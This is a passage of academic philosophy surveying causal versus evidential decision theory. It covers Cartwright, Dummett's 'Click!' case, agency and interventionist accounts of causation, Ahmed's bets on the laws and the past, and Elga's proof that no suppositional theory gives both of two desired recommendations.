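Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, agreed with Russell that causes can't be derived from laws about which things go together, but replied that we can't do without causes. The argument begins with a letter from TIAA, which sold life insurance to college teachers. TIAA wrote that its customers lived longer on average than other insurers' customers, but that it wouldn't be true to tell Cartwright, "if you own a TIAA life insurance policy you'll live longer." Owning a policy is evidence that someone will live longer, but buying one doesn't lengthen their life. Similarly, French canal builders discovered that spraying oil on swamps helped to stop malaria, while burying contaminated blankets did nothing. Cartwright takes this to be a fact about the world, independent of the builders' theories or desires.

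Statistics alone don't reveal which strategies work. Cartwright's example is a population in which smoking causes heart disease but smokers tend to exercise. Here are some invented rates of heart disease:

| | Exercisers | Non-exercisers |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 10% | 40% |
| Non-smokers | 5% | 30% |

Smoking is worse in both columns. But if 90% of smokers exercise and only 10% of non-smokers do, then 13% of smokers get heart disease, compared with 27.5% of non-smokers. Someone who looked only at these totals would take up smoking to lower their risk of heart disease.

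The remedy is to compare smokers with non-smokers within each column, and then average the columns using the share of the whole population that exercises. If that share is one half, the risk is 25% with smoking and 17.5% without it. In Cartwright's general formula, a strategy S is effective for a goal G if and only if:

Σ P(G | S & K) × P(K) > Σ P(G | K) × P(K)

Each K describes the other causes that bear on the goal. As in Lewis's version of CDT, the probability of K doesn't depend on the act. Cartwright notes that the formula has the same structure as the one Skyrms used for Newcomb's problem.

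The result depends on what goes into K. Berkeley's graduate school was once accused of discriminating against women because it rejected a higher proportion of them overall than of men. Statisticians found that the gap mostly disappeared within departments, because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. People accept this as a defence because applying to a crowded department causes rejection. Nobody would have accepted it if the gap had disappeared only when the statisticians grouped applicants by roller-skating ability. We need causal knowledge to pick the right groups, so Cartwright concludes, "The objectivity of strategies requires the objectivity of causal laws."

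This is a good argument that agents need causal beliefs, but it is less clear that those beliefs have to be true. Eagle (2023), in *Causal Fictionalism*, considers whether people could keep their causal talk and models as a useful fiction. The argument also relies on uncontroversial examples. Everyone agrees that buying life insurance is a bad way to live longer, so they agree about what the causal laws have to explain. But in Newcomb's problem, people disagree about which strategy is effective.

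### Which comes first

Causes are usually good means to their effects. Price and Liu ask whether they are good means because they are causes, or causes because they are good means. They compare this to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. *Objectivism* about causation is the view that we can understand causal relations without first knowing what it is rational to do. On this view, it makes sense to give up smoking because smoking causes cancer. *Subjectivism* is the view that what it is rational to do partly settles what counts as a cause. On this view, part of what it means for smoking to cause cancer is that giving up is a sensible way to avoid cancer.

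Objectivists and subjectivists about causation can both accept CDT's formula. An objectivist uses it to work out what to do from beliefs about causes. A subjectivist can do the same in ordinary cases, but also treats the formula as part of the definition of a cause. If it turned out to be rational to do A for the sake of B, a subjectivist would have grounds for saying that A causes B, even if that seemed odd.

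### A word that keeps bills away

The philosopher Michael Dummett described a case of this kind in 1954. Suppose you notice that whenever you say "Click!" before opening an envelope, it turns out not to contain a bill. You keep this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to say "Click!" so that the letter would not be a bill.

The obvious objection is that the envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, so saying the word is either fruitless or redundant. Dummett replied that the word is supposed to have prevented anyone from sending a bill the day before, not to turn a bill into a letter from a friend.

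Price and Liu turn this into a Newcomb problem by charging tuppence for saying "Click!". Suppose a bill costs £5, and that 1% of envelopes contain one when you say it and 50% do when you keep quiet.

| | No bill | Bill | Evidential expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "Click!" | −£0.02 | −£5.02 | −£0.07 |
| Keep quiet | £0 | −£5.00 | −£2.50 |

Keeping quiet is 2p better in both columns, so it dominates. If the word has no influence on the post, CDT recommends keeping quiet, whatever the probability of a bill. EDT recommends saying the word. Over a hundred envelopes, people who say it lose about £7, and people who keep quiet lose about £250. A two-boxer will point out that the first group would have lost £2 less by keeping quiet.

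Dummett later changed his terminology. In 1954 he held that causes can't come after their effects, and described the word as a "quasi-causal" explanation of the missing bills. By 1964 he was willing to talk about backwards causation, and argued that in such a case we would bring about the past in the same sense that we ordinarily bring about the future. His advice about the envelope didn't change, but if the word really prevents bills, CDT also recommends saying it.

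Cartwright's formula can't settle whether the word prevents bills. It holds fixed the other causes of the outcome, except those that the strategy causes. Someone who thinks "Click!" can't influence yesterday's post will hold fixed whether anyone sent a bill, and will find that the word makes no difference, but someone who agrees with Dummett won't hold this fixed, and will find that the word makes a large difference. Cartwright does not rule out Dummett's view, and suggests that if a later factor raised the probability of an earlier one in all the right test situations, it might be best to count the later factor as a cause.

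### Dummett's dilemma

Price and Liu build an argument against objectivist CDT on this disagreement. They call it Dummett's dilemma, though Dummett never stated it himself. It has five steps:

1. According to CDT, the rational option is the one the agent expects to cause the best outcome.
2. People who agree about all the probabilities in the "Click!" case can still disagree about whether saying the word prevents bills.
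3. To settle the matter, a causal decision theorist needs a criterion for causation, which either appeals to rational action or doesn't.
4. If it doesn't, the theorist has to explain why rational agents should respect it, even where people who ignore it do better.
5. If it does, the theorist can't say whether the word prevents bills without first knowing whether it is rational to say it, so CDT can't help anyone decide.

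Time order is the usual example of a criterion that doesn't appeal to rational action. If causes can't come after their effects, saying "Click!" doesn't prevent the bill and taking one box doesn't produce the million. CDT therefore recommends keeping quiet and two-boxing, as its defenders expect. But it is then fair to ask why anyone should lose £250 because of a rule about time.

Price and Liu think the same question arises for any other independent criterion. Papineau (2025), for example, explains causation through structures of laws in which the external inputs are independent of one another. To raise the question, we only need to imagine a reliable correlation that fails the criterion but still seems worth exploiting.

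If rational action instead settles what counts as a cause, the theorist needs an account of rationality that doesn't mention causes. Price and Liu say that this will "presumably" be the evidential one. The evidential account recommends saying the word and taking one box, so both acts count as causes, and CDT gives the same recommendations as EDT.

The argument has a gap at the word "presumably". FDT also recommends one-boxing, but only because the predictor has modelled the agent's decision procedure. Nobody in Dummett's story has done that, so an FDT agent might well save the 2p. A subjectivist who started from FDT would then disagree with one who started from EDT about which relations are causal.

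A causal decision theorist may try to answer the question in step 4 with the counterfactual that if you had kept quiet, there would still have been no bill and you would be 2p richer. Dummett imagined a dispute over such a counterfactual in a version of Newcomb's problem where a psychologist has put either £10 or £1,000 in each of two boxes. Smith opens both boxes, gets £20, and says that opening only one would have got him only £10. Jones answers that if Smith had opened only one, the psychologist would have put £1,000 in each.

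Dummett thought that Smith probably had the better grasp of how English speakers use such sentences, but that this had no bearing on whether Jones should open one box. Price and Liu think he conceded too much and should have disputed Smith's counterfactual, because it may be part of what we mean by "rational" that you shouldn't do something if you know beforehand that you would have done better by doing something else. Smith can defend the counterfactual by holding the past fixed when we imagine a different choice, but then he has to explain why that rule should guide action, which returns him to step 4.

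Stipulating that causation works normally in the story does not help either. The theorist can do this only by using "causation" in the objectivist sense, and Price and Liu question whether causation in that sense should guide action.

Step 4 is persuasive only to people who think doing better in the long run counts for something. Two-boxers will repeat that the predictor gave them worse options. But they are assuming they would have been poorer if they had left the thousand behind, which Jones would dispute. So the dilemma undermines the idea that two-boxers rely on a neutral fact about causes that one-boxers have overlooked, though it doesn't refute two-boxing.

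### Why smokers can keep smoking

An argument that made every correlation count as causal would be useless. The standard test for this flaw is the smoking gene problem, a version of the smoking lesion problem with a gene in place of the lesion. Price and Liu avoid the absurd advice to abstain from smoking by asking who actually ends up better off.

Suppose 1,000 people want to smoke and 600 of them have the gene. Half of the 1,000 abstain to lower their chance of cancer. If the gene affects only the desire to smoke, about 300 of the 500 abstainers will have it, and so will about 300 of the 500 smokers. The abstainers get cancer as often as the smokers and miss the pleasure of smoking. Smoking can still be correlated with cancer in the wider population, because people without the gene are less likely to want to smoke.

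In the gene case, people who abstain in order to avoid cancer are no more likely to avoid it, so even a subjectivist should agree that abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, both sides accept that people who take one box in order to get the million do get it.

The causal decision theorist has to predict the equal cancer rates without assuming the causal facts in dispute. Records of people who gave up smoking for this reason would be enough. If instead only 100 of the 500 abstainers in the records had the gene, while all 500 smokers had it, the abstainers would do better as a group. The case would then resemble Newcomb's problem, and by Price and Liu's method, the agent should abstain.

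Many people would still feel that abstaining was pointless, since nobody can change their genes, so the method doesn't vindicate every causal intuition about smoking. It does vindicate the usual advice in the usual version of the case, but it makes that advice depend on how abstainers fare.

### Crystal balls

Price and Liu support subjectivism with an analogy to objective chance. Lewis held that chances are real, but that we can understand them only through their connection with rational belief. He summed up this connection in the *Principal Principle*:

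C(A | X & E) = x

C is a reasonable initial assignment of degrees of belief, X is the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E is any "admissible" evidence. If you know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should normally be 50% confident that it will. Lewis thought philosophers had no right to call something "chance" until they had shown that knowing about it could constrain rational belief. Step 4 of Dummett's dilemma is the same requirement applied to causation.

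Suppose that a reliable crystal ball shows a fair coin landing tails. Lewis thought you should believe the ball. He classed what it showed as inadmissible evidence, to which the principle doesn't apply. The philosopher Ned Hall preferred to keep the principle without exceptions and say that the ball's presence makes the chances strange. Both would bet on tails. Price and Liu also imagine a hardliner who sees tails in the ball but accepts a bet on heads at even odds because the coin is fair.

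| | A crystal ball shows tails | The "Click!" case |
|---|---|---|
| Make an exception to the principle | Lewis: the chance is still 50%, but expect tails | Dummett in 1954: the word is not a cause, but say it |
| Revise the chance or the cause | Hall: the chance is no longer 50%, so expect tails | Dummett in 1964: the word is a cause, so say it |
| Change nothing | Hardliner: treat heads as 50% likely | Orthodox CDT: the word is not a cause, so keep quiet |

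Price and Liu know of nobody who takes the hard line about chance, but the hard line is the orthodox position about causation. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) accuses Lewis of inconsistency for respecting the crystal ball's evidence while taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Price proposes treating Newcomb problems as cases in which causation is strange.

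But the hardliner accepts a bet on heads while expecting it to lose, whereas the two-boxer gets an extra $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty. A causal decision theorist could therefore reject the hard line about chance without giving up two-boxing.

In one case from Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge*, you can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle who sees the future tells you it will land tails. Lewis's version of causal decision theory (CDT) uses the coin's chances, so it values the bet at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25 and recommends taking it, even though you know you will lose. Gallow calls this terrible advice and attributes it to how Lewis's version specifies what would happen under each option. Your decision to bet doesn't influence how the coin lands, so Gallow argues that you should hold the result fixed as well as the chances.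 The bet is then worth −$50, and CDT recommends refusing it.

Foreknowledge of something you can influence is harder to deal with. Suppose you must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two thirds of the time, or a white one, which lands tails two thirds of the time. Flipping the black coin commits you to a bet that wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin involves no bet. The oracle says the coin you flip will land tails.

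EDT tells you to flip the white coin, since flipping the black one means losing $90. Gallow points out that if you flip the white coin, the oracle was talking about that one, and you have learned nothing about how the black one would have landed. Flipping the black coin would have been worth ⅔ × $90 − ⅓ × $90 = $30. So if *q* is your probability of flipping the black coin, its causal value is $30 − $120*q*. CDT recommends the black coin when *q* is below 25% and the white coin when *q* is above 25%. Gallow thinks CDT is defective because its advice depends on your prediction of your own choice, but the same defect appears in cases that don't involve an oracle.

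### The sticker under the tree

Another of Gallow's cases resembles "Click!". Santa has left one present for you and one for your sister. One contains the toy you want and the other contains a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of them, and the oracle tells you that whichever present you choose will contain the toy. The philosopher John Roberts argued that putting the sticker on your own present is a rational way to get the toy, and concluded that doing so causes Santa to have given it to you. This inference from what is rational to what is a cause is subjectivist.

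Gallow assumes that the conclusion is false and explains its appeal as an illusion of control. Placing the sticker controls what you should believe about the presents, which is easy to confuse with controlling what is in them. To dispel the illusion, Gallow considers a better-informed observer, like the friend who can see inside the opaque box. If your sister has the sticker and must pay $90 to put it on her own present, and you can see the toy inside, paying looks like a waste of money, since she would have the toy anyway. It looks just as wasteful if you can see that her present contains coal.

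This plausibly explains why people might feel that the sticker matters when it doesn't. But it won't persuade anyone who accepts Dummett's argument, because "she would have the toy anyway" is the kind of counterfactual that Jones disputed. If you trust the oracle and can see the toy in your sister's present, you already know that she will put the sticker there. To judge that her $90 is wasted, you have to imagine her putting the sticker elsewhere while the toy stays where it is. Gallow holds the toy fixed because the sticker doesn't influence it, and so relies on the causal claim that Roberts denies.

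### Causation for agents

Subjectivism belongs to an older tradition that explains causation through action. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, traces this "agency theory" to R. G. Collingwood (1940), Douglas Gasking (1955) and G. H. von Wright (1975), and more tentatively to Frank Ramsey (1929). In the best-known modern version, by Peter Menzies and Price (1993), one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second.

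They stated the theory in terms of "agent probabilities", Price's term in *The Practical arrow* for probabilities assessed from the perspective of someone acting. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm for someone only watching it, but the correlation disappears from the perspective of someone who pushes the needle down, because pushing it gives them no reason to expect a storm.

Menzies and Price compared causation to colour. On one familiar theory, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. Defining redness by a human response doesn't make tomatoes any less red, and Menzies and Price thought the same sort of definition could work for causes. They used the comparison to answer several standard objections.

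One objection is that the theory is circular, since "bringing about" is already a causal notion. Menzies and Price replied that people can learn what it is to bring something about by doing it, before they have any general concept of a cause, just as a child can learn what looks red by being shown red things. Some readers took this to mean that people observe a special feeling of agency. Price says he and Menzies meant the experience of doing something, as when a job advertisement asks for teaching experience, which you get only by teaching.

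Price now prefers to stop trying to define causation and instead explain why creatures like us came to talk about causes. A theorist can use causal words in this explanation as long as the creatures didn't need them to get started. This removes the circularity but leaves causation undefined. The account can explain why people disagree about whether taking one box *really* causes the million, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

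Another objection is that the theory makes causation too human. The earth's movement around the sun causes the seasons, though nobody can control it, and it did so before there were people. The comparison with colour suggests a reply. A tomato in a dark cupboard is red because it would look red in daylight. Similarly, the earth's movement is a cause because an agent who could change it would thereby change the seasons, so the definition doesn't require that any agent exists. Price, in *Foreign Perspectives on the Causal Realm*, also describes the relevant point of view abstractly, as that of a deliberating agent, so it needn't be a human one. But the reply depends on a counterfactual about an agent who has never existed, and counterfactuals were already in dispute.

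Fernandes keeps the connection with agency while making a claim about causal relations themselves. On this account, A causes B if and only if deciding on A for the sake of B, in a proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. For example, taking an umbrella causes someone to stay dry because deciding to take it in order to stay dry is good evidence that they will. Fernandes argues that an account of causation must explain why causes matter to us, and that Lewis's doesn't. His account gives rules for evaluating counterfactuals, but doesn't explain why an agent should care about a relation defined by them.

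The account also offers a reason why causes normally come before their effects. Deliberation comes before decision, and Fernandes follows Price in holding that deliberation undermines any evidence the decision would otherwise give about the past. Fernandes argues that even physical accounts that derive the direction of causation from statistical mechanics need something like this to explain why that direction should matter to agents. A predictor who correctly forecasts the results of deliberation 99% of the time is a problem for this explanation, because the decision remains good evidence about the past however carefully the agent deliberates.

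### Keeping causes objective

The philosopher James Woodward accepts that causes are useful for changing things, but rejects the agency theory as too subjective. On Woodward's *interventionist* account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X from outside the system that can affect Y only through X. Natural events can be interventions, because the definition doesn't mention people or what it is rational for them to do.

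Interventionism favours two-boxing because an intervention on your choice would override whatever the predictor had detected in you, leaving the forecast and the contents of the box unchanged. It also suggests why objective causes should guide action. If a decision is itself an intervention, it provides no evidence about its own past, so EDT and CDT recommend the same choice, at least for agents without foreknowledge. Gallow attributes a view of this kind to Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, who argued in 1994 that the two theories share their normative principles and differ only on what happens when someone decides.

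But the predictor's record is strong evidence that decisions in Newcomb's problem are closely tied to whatever the predictor examined, and so aren't interventions. The answer therefore fails in the case where objectivists most need it. Gallow accepts that earlier events influence free choices and make them predictable, and instead defends CDT on the ground that a choice is worth making for what it would bring about. Fernandes objects more generally that Woodward explains control and causation in the same terms, and so can't use one to explain why the other matters.

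Jenann Ismael tries to work out how much of Price's view the objectivist has to reject. In *Causation, perspective and agency*, Ismael agrees with Cartwright that deliberating agents can't do without causal beliefs. In *How do causes depend on us?*, Ismael (2016) distinguishes several ways in which a concept can depend on its users. Whether a place is "abroad" depends on where the speaker lives, so the same sentence can be true for one person and false for another. The word "perennial" depends on us only in that gardeners had a reason to invent it, and whether a plant is perennial doesn't depend on who is asking. Ismael thinks Price's arguments support this more modest, pragmatic kind of dependence. Price objects that Ismael still hasn't explained why we can't affect the past, and thinks the explanation has to mention how agents are oriented in time.

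In *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, DeWitt (2026) defends the view that causation is objective, arguing that Price's case for making it depend on an agent's perspective rests on an unacceptable premise. Drawing on Woodward, DeWitt proposes that human concerns and practices determine which relation we call causation, but that the relation itself doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. DeWitt also argues that Ismael's position is consistent with this realism, although Ismael presents it as a form of perspectivalism. That seems right if the dependence on perspective is only pragmatic, since a relation can be objective even if we noticed it only because it was useful.

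Pragmatist realism gives the objectivist a better answer to Dummett's dilemma than a bare appeal to time order. People care about causes because they singled out a relation that helped them get what they wanted. This explains why it is normally sensible to follow causal beliefs, without making rationality part of what causation is. But in the "Click!" case, following that relation doesn't serve the purpose for which people singled it out. Someone who is guided by it keeps quiet and gets about fifty times as many bills, and the relation's past usefulness isn't much of a reason to go on paying them.

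## Why the past and the laws cannot both be held fixed

People who argue about "Click!" disagree about which facts a choice affects, but CDT has a further problem even where everyone agrees about that. It requires an agent to hold fixed whatever the choice does not affect, which seems to include both the distant past and the laws of nature. But if the agent is part of a deterministic world, the past and the laws together entail what it will choose, so an agent that holds both fixed can't consistently imagine choosing anything else.

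Suppose the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with the laws, entails that you will lower your arm. You can't change that state or the laws. To judge whether raising your arm would be better, you have to imagine raising it, but there is no possible situation in which you raise it and both the ancient state and the laws are the same. The reason, according to Schwarz (2014) in *Decision-making under determinism*, is that the facts outside your causal control are "not closed under logical consequence". You control whether you lower your arm, even though this follows from a state and laws that you don't control.

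Newcomb's problem doesn't raise this difficulty, because even a very reliable forecast doesn't logically entail the choice. You can imagine taking both boxes when the opaque box is full.

### Small miracles

Causal decision theorists who use counterfactuals usually hold nearly all of the past fixed and allow a violation of the laws. On Lewis's 1979 account, you evaluate "if I had raised my arm" by considering worlds that match the actual past until shortly before the act. Then a small "miracle" occurs, such as one extra neuron firing in violation of the actual laws, and your arm goes up. After that, events follow the actual laws again. This works well for ordinary choices, because someone who wonders what would happen if they pressed a button on a washing machine wants to imagine a slight change in their brain while the machine stays the same.

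The miracle account gives stranger results when the laws themselves are at issue. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, discusses an example from the philosopher Cian Dorr. Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law, which is true. Nobody gives him a glass of water during a debate about it. The account implies that if somebody had, the distant past would have been the same but the law would have been false, and Frank's whole career would have been a mistake.

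Dorr prefers to keep the laws and let the past differ. On this view, if you had raised your arm, the entire past would have been different in microscopic detail, though its large-scale history would have been much the same. Most causal decision theorists follow Lewis instead, and the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised two bets in which following Lewis seems to lead to bad advice.

### Betting on the laws

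Ahmed presented one of these bets in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013). *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* gives a version in which you are a scientist finishing a paper on whether a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. Your evidence strongly supports L. You must end the paper by endorsing or denying L, and you care only about being right.

| | L is true | L is false |
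|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | 1 | 0 |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 |

If you are 90% confident of L and don't regard your choice as evidence about it, the expected value in EDT is 0.9 for endorsing L and 0.1 for denying it, so EDT recommends endorsing L.

CDT, with Lewis's counterfactuals, asks how likely it is that you would be right if you endorsed L, and how likely it is that you would be right if you denied it. If you think you are equally likely to do either, the possibilities are:

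| | Probability | Would endorsing be right? | Would denying be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and you endorse it | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| L is true and you deny it | 0.45 | No | No |
| L is false | 0.10 | No | Yes |

In the top row, you endorse L and are right. If you had denied it, the past would have been the same, so your denial would have required a miracle. L would then have been false, and you would have been right to deny it. In the middle row, you deny L and are wrong. If you had endorsed it, L would have been false, so you would still have been wrong. The bottom row assumes that if L is false, it would be false whether you endorsed or denied it.

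Endorsing is worth 0.45 and denying is worth 0.55. If you were more confident that you would endorse L, both values would rise, but denying would still be worth 0.1 more, which is the probability that L is false. Under CDT, the rational choice is therefore to deny a theory you are 90% sure of, and it would be the same even if you were 99% sure.

Schwarz imagines explaining to a colleague why you denied L even though you believe it. You would have to say that, since you denied L, it would have been false if you had endorsed it, so you were going to say something false either way. It is hard to imagine a colleague accepting this defense.

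*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* points out that Lewis's own formula seems to give better advice. If the dependency hypotheses are "L is true" and "L is false", endorsing L is worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1. The two calculations give opposite advice, although they are meant to express the same theory. These look like the right hypotheses, because nobody thinks a scientist's conclusion influences the laws. But a dependency hypothesis has to specify what each option would bring about, and on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the truth of L doesn't imply that denying L would be a mistake.

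### Betting on the past

Ahmed's other bet appears in the manuscript *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Billie offers Suzie two bets on P. Suzie accepts one by raising her hand and the other by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. Suzie is certain that determinism is true but doesn't know what that state was.

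| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

Nothing Suzie does now can affect the world in 10 million BC, and raising her hand pays $9 more than lowering it whether P is true or false. If her probability for P is *p*, raising is worth $11*p* − $1 and lowering is worth $11*p* − $10, so according to CDT she should raise her hand. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. According to EDT, she should therefore lower it. Kment also favours lowering in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, and compares raising to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

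Suzie knows she will neither receive nor lose the $10. If she could exclude those two outcomes, CDT would recommend the same act as EDT. Ahmed replies that CDT doesn't allow this. Before she chooses, Suzie thinks P might be true, and because she can't influence P, CDT requires her to keep the same probability for P when she imagines raising her hand. The $10 therefore counts in favour of raising it, although she is certain she won't get the money.

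In a simpler case with higher stakes, from Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she is 99% sure is true. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if it is true, it and the laws determine that she won't bet. CDT assigns the bet an expected value of 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. Yet if she bets, she will lose $10 unless the laws fail.

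Some causal decision theorists accept that Simone should bet. They can say, as two-boxers do, that the past is settled and that she should do whatever would be best given that past. Ahmed thinks betting on the past is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem. Everyone he tried it on, in seminars and pubs, preferred to lower their hand, and the causal decision theorists among them insisted that CDT must agree. Newcomb's problem also requires a far-fetched predictor, whereas many sensible people believe in determinism.

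This survey of intuitions is weaker evidence than it appears. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (2021), thinks raising looks like the better choice, because the ancient state works like a prediction that Suzie can't affect. Schwarz also suspects that the way the story is told makes lowering attractive. If Billie settles the bets by watching Suzie's hand, Suzie's winnings depend on her hand and not on anything that happened in 10 million BC. Lowering it would then be the right choice under CDT too. People who picture the story this way are right to favour lowering, but their judgement doesn't count against CDT.

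A causal decision theorist might also say that Suzie isn't free if determinism is true, so CDT has no advice for her. Ahmed answers that decision theory is supposed to apply to the decisions people actually face, whether or not these turn out to be free in the strictest sense. He adds a version with chancy laws. Suppose a past state Q is 20% likely given that Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely given that she lowers it, and the payoffs are:

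| | Q is true | Q is false | Evidential expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $3 | −$1 | −$0.20 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$3 | $0.20 |

Raising pays $2 more in each column, so CDT still recommends it. But in this version the past and the laws don't entail what Suzie does, so she can hold both fixed and still imagine either act. The case is an ordinary Newcomb problem in which an ancient state replaces the forecast, and a two-boxer has no new reason to worry.

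### If the laws stay fixed

CDT yields the recommendations Ahmed prefers for both the scientist and Suzie if it is combined with Dorr's counterfactuals. The laws then stay the same whichever conclusion the scientist writes, and P is true if Suzie lowers her hand and false if she raises it. But Schwarz shows that the problem recurs when the agent has good evidence about the past.

Suppose God describes the state of the early universe to you, and you know that this state and the laws entail that you will lower your arm. Raising your arm would signal that God's description is false. You want to signal the truth, so it seems you should lower your arm. But if the laws are held fixed, the early universe would have been different had you raised your arm, and your signal would have been true. On this account, raising your arm in a deterministic world never gives you a worse result than lowering it,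 and gives you a better one if God's description is false anyway, so under CDT you should raise your arm and contradict God.

In another version, you raise your arm to reject the combination of the laws and God's description, and lower it to accept both. Together, the two entail that you lower your arm, so if you raise it you are certain to be signalling the truth, while if you lower it you are only very likely to be. Even EDT therefore recommends rejecting a combination for which you have excellent evidence. An evidentialist can reply that nobody who raises their arm is ever wrong, but the advice is still odd for someone who wants to say what the evidence supports.

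### Elga's two cases

Each of these arguments targets a particular way of imagining what would have happened. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) compares arguing against versions of CDT one at a time to whack-a-mole, since a new version might still recommend both betting on laws you think are true and doing the equivalent of two-boxing when the payoff depends on the distant past. Elga proves that no theory in a very broad class can make both recommendations.

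The class consists of *suppositional decision theories*, which value an option by its expected utility on the supposition that the agent takes it. Let P(X ‖ A) be the probability of X on the supposition that the agent does A, and let v(w) be the value of a possible world w. Then:

U(A) = Σ P(w ‖ A) × v(w)

The only requirement on supposing A is that it turns the agent's probabilities into new ones that obey the usual rules and give A probability 1. EDT and the main versions of CDT all meet this requirement, and differ only in how they define P(X ‖ A), the probability of X on the supposition that A.

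Elga's cases use two propositions. The first, D, is that certain deterministic regularities, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, are laws of nature without exceptions. The second, H, is that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. H is only about the state of the world in 1900, so it can be true even if D is false. You think D is more likely true than false, and you are certain that your choice influences neither D nor the state of the world in 1900.

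Elga's version of *betting on the laws* has you endorse D by raising your hand or deny it by not raising your hand:

| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | 1 | 0 |
| Don't raise hand | 0 | 1 |

In *Newcomb on the past*, your beliefs and options are the same, but you no longer care about D. You want H to be true, which is worth M > 0, and you slightly prefer not to raise your hand, which is worth T > 0.

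| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
| Don't raise hand | M + T | T |

If M is a million and T is a thousand, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. Not raising your hand corresponds to two-boxing, and it is better by T in each column. Someone who trusts causal reasoning will therefore want to raise their hand in Betting on the Laws, because D is probably true, but not in Newcomb on the Past, because they cannot influence H.

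### The proof

The proof concerns how a suppositional theory could distribute probability over the four combinations of H and D. The same numbers apply to both cases because your beliefs are the same in both.

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you don't | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from the definition of H. If H and D are both true, you raise your hand, so "H and D" is impossible if you don't raise it. If D is true and you raise your hand, the state of the world in 1900 together with D entailed that you would, so H is true. "D, not H" is therefore impossible if you raise it. Each row adds up to 1, and none of the numbers can be negative.

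In betting on the laws, raising your hand pays 1 if D is true, so its expected utility is a. Not raising it pays 1 if D is false, so its expected utility is d + f. If raising your hand is the right choice, then:

d + f < a

In Newcomb on the past, raising your hand is worth M(a + b). Not raising it is worth (M + T)d + Te + Tf, which equals Md + T, because d + e + f = 1. If not raising your hand is the right choice, then:

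M(a + b) < Md + T

a + b − d < T/M

Causal reasoning favours keeping your hand down however small T is compared with M. So a + b − d must be smaller than every positive number, which means it can't be above 0. It follows that:

a ≤ d − b

Putting the two results together gives d + f < a ≤ d − b, and therefore:

f + b < 0

But f and b are probabilities, so their sum can't be negative. No suppositional theory gives both of the desired recommendations.

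The algebra reflects a conflict. In Newcomb on the past, a theory can recommend keeping your hand down only if it makes H at least as likely when you imagine keeping it down as when you imagine raising it. But if you keep your hand down, H can be true only if D is false. So the theory has to make D unlikely when you imagine keeping your hand down, and that makes denying D look like a good bet.

### Holding both fixed

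Elga also proves a companion result that doesn't depend on what you ought to do in either case. Suppose a causal decision theorist simply requires H and D to keep their original probabilities whichever option you imagine. For H, this means that a + b = d. For D, it means that a = e = P(D). Substituting these into d + e + f = 1 gives:

(a + b) + a + f = 1

Since b and f can't be negative, a, the probability of D, can't be more than ½. So if you think D is more likely true than false, no way of supposing your options can leave the probabilities of both H and D unchanged.

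Suppose P(D) = 0.9 and stays at 0.9 whichever option you imagine. When you imagine raising your hand, H is true wherever D is, so H has a probability of at least 0.9. When you imagine not raising it, H is false wherever D is true, so H has a probability of at most 0.1. The state of the world in 1900 then seems to depend heavily on whether you raise your hand. You could instead hold H at 0.9, but then D would have a probability of at most 0.1 when you imagine not raising your hand. You can't keep both at 0.9 in that case, because H and D would be incompatible and their probabilities would add up to 1.8.

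The theories respond to the conflict as follows when D has a probability of 0.9, your choice isn't evidence about D, and M is much larger than T:

| | Betting on the laws | Newcomb on the past |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, holding the past fixed | Don't raise | Don't raise |
| CDT, holding the laws fixed | Raise | Raise |
| EDT | Raise | Raise |

The proof is a problem mainly for causal decision theorists, who want to raise their hand in one case but not in the other. It does not count against EDT by EDT's own standards, because EDT does not require agents to ignore evidence about the past.

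### How far the result reaches

Elga's proof doesn't use counterfactuals, miracles or causes, so a causal decision theorist can't escape it by finding a better account of any of these while keeping the rest of the framework. It applies to the theories of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce, and to suppositional theories that haven't been proposed yet. But it assumes that a theory uses the same rule of supposition in both cases. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, points out that it also assumes you have the same probabilities in both. The attempts to repair CDT question these assumptions as well as the two recommendations.

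The proof does not refute the claim that choices have causal influence. Raising your hand still causes it to go up, and still causes other people to think you are endorsing D. But the proof does show that we can't always imagine other choices by changing only what the choice affects and leaving everything else as it was. This rule works well enough in most decisions, because a tiny change to the laws or to the microscopic past makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. It fails in Ahmed's and Elga's cases because the payoffs there depend on those changes.

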